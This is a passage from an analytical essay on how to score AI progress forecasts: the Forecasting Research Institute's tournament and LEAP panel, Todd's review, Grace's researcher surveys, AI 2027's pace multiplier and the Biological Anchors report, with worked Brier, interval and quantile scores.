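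Carlini's respondents disagreed with one another by more than their stated ranges allowed, so many of them must have been overconfident, though nobody could yet say which ones. This kind of test can only detect overconfidence, not rule it out. If all the respondents had given the same narrow range, they would have passed and could still all have been wrong.

The AI Digest respondents did better, at least on benchmarks, but their task was easier because they were forecasting about one year ahead, could see the latest scores and only had to be 80% sure. Carlini's questions reach as far as 2030, and uncertainty about growth rates adds up over that time.

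Carlini's view that forecasts need wide ranges changed little. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) wrote that it would not be surprising if language models outperformed human experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years, or if, five years on, they were merely better and cheaper in the ordinary way. Someone who finds both outcomes plausible should give ranges so wide that they look almost useless.

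### Revenue and the choice of growth rate

The revenue question is the survey's clearest test of growth-rate reasoning because many respondents explained their answers. They commonly assumed that revenue would grow two to three times in a year, but it grew about 4.8 times.

Epoch AI considered whether people had misread the question and predicted revenue for the whole year, which for a fast-growing company is far below its annualized revenue in December. Of the 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue, only two clearly referred to the full-year total, and the rest were vague, so misreading probably explains little of the error.

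The outdated starting figure explains more of the miss. The median forecast of $16 billion is 3.4 times the $4.7 billion that respondents saw. The same multiple of the correct figure, about $6.4 billion, is about $22 billion. On a logarithmic scale, the outdated figure accounts for about half of the miss and the low growth rate for the other half. Cotra later made a smaller version of the same mistake with time horizons.

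Respondents could have made better forecasts by extrapolating from the revenue figures on the survey page. OpenAI's annualized revenue grew from $1.6 billion in December 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024, a factor of 2.25 in eight months. Another sixteen months at that growth rate would have brought it to about $18 billion by December 2025. Anthropic's grew from $100 million in September 2023 to a projected $1 billion at the end of 2024, and another year at that growth rate would have brought it to about $6 billion.

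| Method | Combined revenue at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Median forecast | $16 billion |
| Correct starting figure, tripled | $19 billion |
| Correct starting figure, times 3.4 | $22 billion |
| Each company continues at its own earlier rate | $25 billion |
| Result | $30.4 billion |

This backtest has the usual advantages of hindsight, and two data points per company are weak evidence of a trend. A cautious forecaster had good reason to expect growth to slow as the companies got bigger. But that was a separate judgement, which a forecaster could have expressed as a distribution, with perhaps a 30% chance that growth would not slow. The 42% of ranges that missed the result left too little room for growth to hold steady or speed up.

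Extrapolation can also go wrong when scores have a ceiling. Some respondents forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximums for its tasks. Epoch AI suspects that they had not considered the limit. For SWE-bench Verified, some respondents argued that scores rise quickly through the middle of an S-curve until they are near the top, so they forecast about 90%. The actual scores were lower.

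Even people who extrapolate the same benchmark can arrive at very different trends. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) revisits Todd's March 2025 article, which projected a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued. Models had reached 94% by September 2026. In January 2025, two months before the original article, the median AI Digest respondent had already expected 40% by the end of 2025.

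## The record of expert and superforecaster panels

Anyone could answer the AI Digest survey or join Metaculus, but the organisers of a panel choose participants for their knowledge of a subject or their record as forecasters. Forecasters with exceptional records are called *superforecasters*. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) applies the term mostly to people who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency. Others earned the title on a public forecasting site.

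From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which gave superforecasters and subject specialists the same questions. It had 169 participants and 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic about long-run threats, especially AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers.

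Both groups underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. One of the benchmarks, QuALITY, tests reading comprehension on long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
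|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the benchmarks, these figures are presumably the chances of a score at least as high as the actual one. If so, the MATH result fell at about the 79th percentile of the experts' forecast, MMLU at the 75th and QuALITY at the 57th. These are on the high side, but a well-calibrated forecaster would see such results quite often. The same results fell at about the 91st, 93rd and 80th percentiles of the superforecasters' forecasts, which is harder to attribute to bad luck. Only the Olympiad result greatly surprised both groups.

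The percentages show which way the groups erred, but they would make a bad score because they reward optimism without limit. A forecaster certain that AI would reach 100% on every benchmark would have given all three benchmark results a probability of 1 and beaten everyone.

### Worse on AI, equally good overall

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the tournament's most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

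The superforecasters' caution helped them on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but they were more accurate only on AI.

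The other reason is that a single question has little effect on an average. The two groups' Brier scores differed by 0.12 on the Olympiad question, which would change an average over 38 yes-or-no questions by only 0.003. Many of the tournament's questions were also about unlikely events that did not happen, and almost any sensible forecast does well on those. A forecast of 2% gets a Brier score of 0.0004 and a forecast of 5% gets 0.0025, so such questions pull everyone's averages together.

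An overall ranking is therefore a poor guide to whose AI forecasts to trust. But the evidence that AI specialists forecast AI better is also weak. All four AI outcomes depended on language models improving faster than people expected in mid-2022, so they are closer to one independent test than to four. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a 2025 review of AI risks, reports that in the forecasting contests Steinhardt began in 2021, experts underestimated progress even more than the hired forecasters did.

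Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individually they failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. These formulas did well because many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, although predicting no change would have been very inaccurate for MATH.

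Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the medians beat a forecast of no change, but none that they beat a forecast that the trend would continue. A median cancels errors in opposite directions, so it could do little to correct the forecasts of AI benchmarks, where both groups were too low.

The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. Short-run accuracy in the tournament had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risks, so the current scores cannot show which group to trust on those risks.

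### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The tournament collected its forecasts before ChatGPT came out, and the outcomes weren't known until years later. In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which sends its members a new survey about once a month and is due to continue through 2028. At its public launch that November, the panel had 339 experts: 119 who worked on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. It also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

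Murphy and colleagues wanted the kind of expert a policymaker would consult, so they invited highly cited researchers, staff of AI companies and think tanks, and people on *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential figures in AI. Most people they invited did not take part. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members often worry about AI, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who answered. Staff of the top AI labs made up 18% of those invited but 8% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these imbalances, and the results hardly changed. Reweighting can't correct for differences within a group, for instance if lab employees who agree to monthly surveys think differently from those who refuse.

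Each survey has five or six questions, with background information, past figures where they exist, and detailed rules for resolution. The questions take three forms:

- **Probabilities.** Will AI solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by a given date? These are seven famous mathematical problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000.
- **Percentiles.** What will be the highest score on FrontierMath by a given date? Panelists usually give a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile.
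- **Single figures.** What share of the panel will agree in 2030 that current AI has a certain limitation?

Experts get $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and superforecasters get $1,000. The institute also awards accuracy prizes based on proper scoring rules, which most earlier surveys of AI experts lacked. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes. Panelists also explain their answers in writing.

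By asking forecasters to predict what the panel itself will say, the institute can resolve questions on matters that nobody measures, such as whether AGI exists. These forecasts are also easy to misread. The institute at first published some predicted vote shares as probabilities, then corrected the mistake after readers of its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, objected.

The panel has also had trouble with starting figures. One question was what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. Panelists saw a current figure of 2%, from an early version of an economics paper. A later version gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert's forecast of 18% was therefore nine times the figure they saw but only about four times the better estimate. We can't tell from the forecast alone whether the experts would have stood by a ninefold or a fourfold increase.

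On that question, the median expert's 25th and 75th percentiles were 9% and 28%. Murphy and colleagues also averaged all the experts' distributions into one, whose 25th and 75th percentiles were 7.3% and 34.6%. Across the panel's percentile questions, about half the variance of these combined distributions came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. A combined distribution is useful for showing how much opinion varies, but evaluators should not score it alone, because if every expert were well calibrated, the average of their distributions would generally be too wide.

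### How the panel's first forecasts have done

The panel's early forecasts about benchmarks quickly went out of date. When its first survey began, the best FrontierMath score was 19%. The median expert expected 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of experts gave a median forecast of 90% or higher. Todd, a panel member, puts the best score at 94% by September 2026. With more than four years left, AI had already passed the median 2030 forecasts of about three-quarters of the experts.

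Experts also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. In the survey of November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on its hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader replied that the set then had only 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 had solved five. The previous leaders had solved one each, and three different problems between them. Each problem was worth almost seven percentage points, so the median forecast for 2026 came to about two problems, and a few lucky solutions could raise the top score substantially. The result is therefore weaker evidence about programming ability, but this doesn't excuse the experts' error,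 since they were predicting the score itself and should have allowed for noise.

By spring 2026 panelists were changing their minds. In the survey of April and May, the institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how much AI would matter by 2040, on a ten-level scale of technologies. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the people who answered both times:

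| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, which halved the gap between the two groups. The same people answered each time, so a change of membership can't explain the shift. Still, 15% of participants rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. Many were probably just giving a different rough answer to a vague question, and only the small excess of rises over falls looks like learning.

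The median forecast for AGI in the same survey was 2050. AGI meant a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports a later survey in which experts gave a 0.3% chance of a catastrophe linked to AI by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. If none happens by 2030, these experts' Brier scores will be only slightly better than those of people who said 3%.

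### Todd's count of eighteen months of forecasts

In October 2026 Todd reviewed various groups' forecasts from the previous 18 months and concluded that almost everybody had expected too little AI progress. Superforecasters and the public did worst, and AI experts did somewhat better. Only AI company leaders were too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd suggests that anyone who took the leaders' six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

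| Outcome | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualized revenue | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd made the FrontierMath forecast formally for LEAP after joining in August 2025, and it was not part of the March 2025 article. Todd's 53% for LiveCodeBench Pro is higher than the institute's 33%. If both figures refer to the same set of 15 problems, 53% would be eight problems. Both figures are well above the forecasts.

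The revenue forecast repeats the error AI Digest's respondents made. It allows for revenue to roughly triple in 2026, after growing almost fivefold the year before.

Todd gives two reasons for forecasting too little progress. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast progress halfway between the two trends, much as Cotra did with time horizons. Todd also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Near the top of a benchmark, the ratio of solved to unsolved problems is a better guide than doublings of the score. Todd's FrontierMath forecast of 32% implied that AI would solve about one problem for every two it failed, but at the actual score of 94% it solves almost 16 for every one it fails, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 33 on this measure.

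The count is an honest look back by someone who published numbers, but it isn't a score, because it includes both formal forecasts and remarks from the March 2025 article. Todd says roughly three of the remarks were on track and three or four were too slow, but that judgment depends a good deal on who is reading them.

For the formal forecasts, Todd counts how many results fell inside a stated interval: three did, and two were far above it. If these were LEAP's usual ranges from the 25th to the 75th percentile, a calibrated forecaster would expect two or three hits out of five, so the number of hits is about right. What looks bad is the size and direction of the misses, which a count of hits leaves out. Counting hits also favours people who give very wide ranges. For the 80% time horizon, Todd's range was about five to nine hours. Suppose another forecaster had said one to 40 hours. Treating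 both as 50% ranges, the interval score adds four points for every hour by which the result misses:

| Range | Score if the result is 7 hours | Score if it is 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 9 hours | 4 | 16 |
| 1 to 40 hours | 39 | 39 |

The wide range is a hit both times and Todd's is a hit only once, yet Todd's has the better score in both cases.

Several of the questions are not due until 31 December, so a count made in October includes every forecast that AI has already overtaken and none of those it will fail to reach. This makes the forecasters look more cautious than they were, and it is the same kind of leakage that Paleka and colleagues found in backtests. For example, Todd's own median of $225 billion for the revenue of the leading AI companies counts for now as one of the three hits, though Todd thinks it may prove too high. The time horizon forecast is also for the end of the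 year.

This bias can't explain the misses on FrontierMath or LiveCodeBench Pro, which were too large. But it does make the comparison between groups less certain, because the boldest forecasters' errors have yet to show up. Todd also agrees that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Most had expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%, a much smaller miss than on the benchmarks. "Almost everyone underestimated AI" is a fair summary for mathematics, programming and revenue, but not for the wider economy.

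To score the panels properly, an evaluator would start with a fixed list of questions and include every forecast each person made on them, with its date. The dates matter when judging the size of a miss. LEAP asked about METR's horizons between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and a forecast of three hours by December would be a far worse miss if someone made it then than if they had made it the previous summer. The evaluator would wait for each deadline, score the whole distribution, and score a simple trend forecast the same way. The evaluator could then say how much worse the superforecasters did than the experts, and whether either group beat the trend forecast.

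### Surveys of AI researchers

The longest record comes from surveys of people who publish at the main AI conferences. Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, ran one in 2016 and got 352 replies. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the results, acknowledges that political experts did worse than crude extrapolation in a long-running study. It argues that AI experts may still be able to foresee AI progress because technical progress is often regular even when single breakthroughs are not, and because averaging many opinions helps. It also notes that many of the survey's milestones were predicted to happen within a decade, so people could check the forecasts.

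In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared the researchers' median dates for 32 milestones with what AI had done by 2023 and judged the overall result "just right". Six milestones had come early, six had come late, and only one result fell outside the researchers' 90% intervals. They had even picked 2023 as the year AI would write a good high school history essay.

That verdict has the same flaw as Todd's count, though its conclusion was kinder. All six early milestones had a median date of 2026, so they were not yet due. In Alexander's own table, two of the 11 milestones with a median date of 2023 or before arrived on time and none early. The 2016 researchers had been too optimistic on the questions that were due. For example, AI still could not fold laundry as well as the best humans or beat them at the video game Angry Birds.

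Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with the same wording and about 740 mostly different researchers. By the time Alexander wrote, nine of the milestones had happened, all earlier than the median forecast and eight of them outside the 90% interval. Some had happened before the survey. For example, the researchers expected a poker program to beat top professionals in 2027, but one had done so in 2019. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey and met five more milestones, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

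Alexander argues that many respondents were choosing a waiting time that sounded reasonable more than forecasting. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later. Someone with a fixed view and no new information would have kept the same date, while someone who always says "about five years away" would have moved it by six years. If he is right, the 2016 researchers' good guess about history essays was partly luck, since the same habit gave bad answers six years later.

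In 2016, Grace asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2061. When she asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, it was 2138. The 77-year gap between answers to nearly the same question suggests that most respondents had no settled distribution to score. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing, selection and anchoring among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, and notes that the dates these surveys forecast have kept moving earlier.

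Mathematics shows how far behind those dates still were. The 2016 researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top journal in 2066, and the 2022 researchers expected it in 2037. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that by July 2026 AI had made highly significant contributions to research mathematics on its own, including on the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry. In September 2026, according to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, though formal validation could take several years, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd collects several forecasts of a result like that, and LEAP has its own:

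| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| More than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | Median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem |
| LEAP's experts, August and September 2025 | Median 60% chance by 2040, with AI at least helping substantially |
| Todd | 7% chance by December 2027 |

If the Millennium Prize solution holds up, the researchers' median was about 28 years too late. Todd's 7% would have a Brier score of 0.86, close to the worst possible. The LEAP experts' 60% would score a much better 0.16, but mostly because their deadline, 2040, was so late. A quarter of them gave 30% or less for that date, and another quarter gave at least 81%. Panelists also gave probabilities for earlier deadlines, and adding up the Brier scores across all the deadlines would penalize an expert who was fairly confident about 2040 but had almost ruled out 2027. The researchers' median date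 can't be scored that way, because a median of 2054 is compatible with either a 20% chance or no chance by 2027.

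## Grading the authors of AI growth models

Panelists usually give numbers and a few sentences of explanation. Other forecasters publish a whole model of AI progress, or a detailed story built on one, so readers can check the parts as well as the conclusion. The best-known story is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which describes how AI might automate all coding early in 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year. The team wrote that their goal was predictive accuracy, though they could depict only one of many possible futures.

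In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the AI 2027 timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group began writing. At publication, the group thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their medians were later. The project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines* gives Kokotajlo's median for superhuman coding as 2028 and Lifland's as 2030. Lifland also said in the interview that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that a detailed story offers specific hypotheses, even if each one is unlikely.

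### The pace of progress

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened by February 2026. For each quantitative prediction, they estimated a "pace of progress" multiplier, which is 1 if reality is keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 if it is moving half as fast.

In its simplest form, the multiplier is the time something took in the scenario divided by the time it really took. The scenario had $500 billion company valuations in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI was worth $300 billion in April and $500 billion by October, six months after publication. For that prediction, the multiplier was about 2/6, or 0.33.

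Overall, Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted. The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 72% to 74.5%, while the scenario predicted 85% by mid-2025. Growth in computing power was mostly on pace, and OpenAI's annualized revenue, at about $20 billion, was slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. They had therefore expected too much progress overall, whereas Todd found that nearly everyone had expected too little.

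The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which Lifland and Kokotajlo consider less central than what AI can do, so they averaged within categories first. That gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In July they added a note that newer data pointed to about 75%, and in August *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* gave a range of 70% to 90%.

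A pace can be converted into an arrival date. If the scenario's date for automated coding is January 2027, 21 months after publication, dividing 21 by the pace gives:

| Grading | Pace | Automated coding |
|---|---|---|
| February, averaged by category | 58% to 66% | December 2027 to April 2028 |
| February, mean of all predictions | 75% | August 2027 |
| February, median of all predictions | 84% | May 2027 |
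| August | 70% to 90% | March to October 2027 |

The choice of average alone moves the February date by up to 11 months. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and after allowing for that they moved the start of the takeoff to mid-2028.

### One set of measurements, two grades

The scores in the February grading differed most for METR's 80% time horizon, which was growing at 1.04 times the pace of one AI 2027 curve and 0.66 times the pace of another.

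The slower grade comes from the graph the project published with the scenario. The graph was supposed to show a horizon that takes 15% less time to double each time. If the first doubling takes four months, the next takes 3.4 and the one after that 2.9. Infinitely many doublings take a total of 4/0.15 months, or about 27, so the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date.

The code mistakenly made each doubling of the horizon's *logarithm* 15% faster, rather than each doubling of the horizon itself. Doubling a logarithm squares the number, so a horizon of four minutes goes to 16 minutes and then to 256. The result also depends on the unit. Four minutes is 240 seconds, and 240 squared is 57,600 seconds, or 16 hours rather than 16 minutes.

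The faulty curve rose too steeply in 2025 but was close to the intended curve by the start of 2027. Neither curve came from the project's timelines model. The 1.04 figure comes from a central trajectory of that model, chosen from the simulations that, like the scenario, reach superhuman coding in March 2027.

In spring 2025, Alexander and Kokotajlo cited new AI models that landed on the published curve as early support for their forecast. *Response to titotal's critique* argues that they understated their case, because the same models would have been ahead of the central trajectory. That is correct, but the graph didn't show that trajectory. A grader should use 0.66 to judge the published forecast and 1.04 to judge the underlying model.

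The two grades also don't show how the scenario compares with real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the scenario's horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the scenario's horizons were 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's. This gap is evidence against using METR's figure to predict when AI will take over research, but it doesn't refute a forecast of the figure itself, because METR measures performance on its own tasks.

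The critic, titotal, also found a mistake in the timelines model itself. The model assumed that AI was speeding up AI research by a factor of 1.1 at the start and would speed it up by a factor of 8.5 once it reached superhuman coding. For the halfway point, the code used the geometric mean of these two factors, 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the gains above 1, which were 0.1 and 7.5, giving a factor of 1.87. Running the faulty version backwards produced factors below 1, which would mean that earlier AI had slowed research down.

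Fixing this delayed the median date for superhuman coding by nine months. Together with other corrections, many of them from another critic, it moved the median under Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The project paid each critic $500. Lifland's personal median had already been 2030, because he expected factors outside the model to cause delays.

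### Why the multiplier is not a score

A pace of 65% is itself a parameter. It summarises 15 comparisons in one rate, with weights the graders choose. Anyone who turns it into a date assumes that the rate will hold, which is a strong assumption for a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development.

Lifland and Kokotajlo use the multiplier mainly to revise their forecasts. A footnote to *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* describes the method as writing down a concrete trajectory, waiting, checking whether events are roughly on track, and then speeding up or slowing down one's picture of the future. They present it as an addition to their other methods. In August, it led Kokotajlo to move his forecast for automated coding only one month earlier. The multiplier is a sensible rule of thumb for this purpose, and it is easier to understand than an average log score.

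It has several weaknesses as a grade. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so one category at 1.3 and another at 0.7 average to a perfect 1. The grader can also change the list of predictions. The August regrade dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the bad miss on SWE-bench Verified, along with older predictions about computing power. Removing expired predictions makes sense for tracking the current pace, but it makes the rise from 65% hard to interpret. Public concern about AI was the scenario's worst miss, and the update raises the possibility that a different measure of it would have been better. That may well be true, but the measure should have been chosen before the result was known.

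Errors in starting values can also distort a grade. The scenario estimated *uplift*, or how much AI was speeding up AI software research. The AI Futures Project later decided that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as that original starting value, so a year of real growth looked like almost none. In reply to a reader, the project said this arguably made the grade too harsh.

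The multiplier also ignores how sure the forecaster was. Suppose two people had predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified for mid-2025, each with an 80% range. The interval score adds ten points for every percentage point by which the result misses such a range:

| Range | Pace, interpolating from 72% | Interval score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 90% | 0.19 | 65 |
| 72% to 92% | 0.19 | 20 |

The pace is the same for both, but only one had allowed for what happened. If Kokotajlo and colleagues had given three quantiles for each prediction, an evaluator could have counted how many results fell inside the ranges, scored each range, and scored a simple trend forecast on the same questions.

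They do now publish quantiles for the arrival of an automated coder. In August, Kokotajlo's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles were January 2027, November 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's were June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070, and those of their colleague Brendan Halstead were January 2027, January 2029 and January 2050. Adding up the quantile losses, in months, for two possible arrival dates gives:

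| Forecaster | Loss if it arrives in January 2028 | Loss if it arrives in January 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 5 | 104 |
| Halstead | 34 | 64 |
| Lifland | 64 | 82 |

Most of Lifland's loss comes from the 2070 figure, which would matter less on a logarithmic scale. The AI Futures Project revises these forecasts about once a quarter, so an evaluator could also score them in sequence. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028.

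The outcome will be harder to establish than the forecasts. An AI counts as an automated coder if the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, and no company is likely to test this. The forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so nobody can score them if governments slow it down.

### From behind schedule to five months ahead

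The project changed its assessment again on 10 November 2026, five days after METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) summarise METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They converted this into a speed-up of 1.7 from AI alone, five months ahead of the scenario.

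On the scale of the earlier grades, this is a pace of about 24/19, or 1.26. Uplift had been one of the measures furthest behind in August, but now a closely related measure was ahead. All the forecasters expected AI to match the best human AI researchers in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed it down.

This time the project's model had also given a probability. Less than three months earlier, its most aggressive version put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November at under 4%. If the speed-up really was that large, the Brier score is at least 0.92 and the log score at least 3.2. Lifland and colleagues reported the miss themselves and listed possible reasons for it. That is much more informative than another change in the pace.

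It is less clear whether the event happened. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If the true speed-up from AI is equally likely to be above or below 1.7, the expected Brier score is only about 0.46. Outsiders can't narrow this down, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### What went wrong with Biological Anchors

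Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report was the most influential AI forecast of its time. It used comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate how much computing power it would take to train an AI as capable as a person. It then projected when someone could afford that much, given the price of computing, the willingness to spend and algorithmic progress. Its central estimate was around 2050. In November 2026, Cotra wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

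Alexander reviewed the report in an article that became an episode of the same name, Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He credits Cotra with foreseeing the AI boom and introducing ideas such as time horizons. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes his diagnosis of the inputs:

| Input | Alexander's verdict |
|---|---|
| Price of computing | Close |
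| Willingness to spend | Close |
| Length of training runs | Left out |
| Algorithmic progress | 30% a year, when it was really 200% |

At 30% a year, algorithms become about 14 times as efficient in a decade. At 200%, they become about 59,000 times as efficient.

Cotra's figure came mainly from a study by Hernandez and Brown, which measured how much the computing needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, fell over time. They found that efficiency doubled about every 16 months, or grew 68% a year. Cotra rounded this down and admitted that it was the least certain part of the report. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet was an easy one.

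A simplified model shows how much this input matters. Suppose AI in 2020 needed ten more orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of *effective compute*, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. Cheaper chips and higher spending add 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, and algorithms add the rest.

| Algorithmic progress | Orders of magnitude a year, in total | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
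| 30% a year | 0.51 | 2039 |
| 68% a year | 0.63 | 2036 |
| 200% a year | 0.88 | 2031 |

The real report used wide distributions, and many of its cases required more computing, so its dates were later. A related model by the researcher Tom Davidson had a similar problem. According to *Response to titotal's critique*, correcting some of the model's key parameters would move its median for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030.

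One reader at Astral Codex Ten doubted that a single input had made Cotra's forecast too late. The reader suggested that social pressure might have fixed a respectable date in advance, and that Cotra would have adjusted something else if the figure for algorithmic progress had been higher. Alexander replied that Hernandez and Brown's was the only study of algorithmic progress at the time, and that the date would still have been far too late if Cotra had rounded their figure up. The reader answered that when Cotra later shortened the forecast, the update listed about five changes, none of which simply raised algorithmic progress. The model evidently had other inputs that a reasonable person could have set differently. One forecast can't settle the disagreement, but publishing the distribution for each input beforehand would make such adjustments visible.

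The report also shows a danger of grading only observable outcomes. Someone who checked its price and spending projections a few years later would have graded it highly, and might then have trusted its predicted date more.

### Inputs people can check and inputs they must infer

Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, released in May 2023, resembles Biological Anchors but estimates the computing requirement for transformative AI from how language models improve with scale. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute replaced some of its inputs with forecasts from the institute's 2022 tournament. Transformative AI here means AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year.

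| | Epoch AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million (2023) | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) |
| Yearly growth in that spending | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Yearly algorithmic progress | 62% to 347% | 23% to 58% | 41% to 70% |
| Model's median date for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |

Epoch's ranges are 80% intervals. The others combine the forecasters' median 5th and 95th percentiles, so the widths aren't strictly comparable.

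Growth in spending made the most difference to the date, closely followed by algorithmic progress. People can check spending, at least in principle. The superforecasters' median for 2024 spending was below Epoch's estimate for 2023. One tournament team wrote that training costs seemed stuck at around $10 million, and another wrote that the days of easy money might be over. Cotra's spending projection from two years earlier was much better. The growth rates need more careful comparison, because the tournament's figures are averages up to 2050 and allow for a later plateau.

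Even spending is only partly observable, since companies rarely publish what a training run cost. In early 2026, a year after GPT-4.5's release, Lifland and Kokotajlo could not tell whether any company had done a substantially larger run than that model's.

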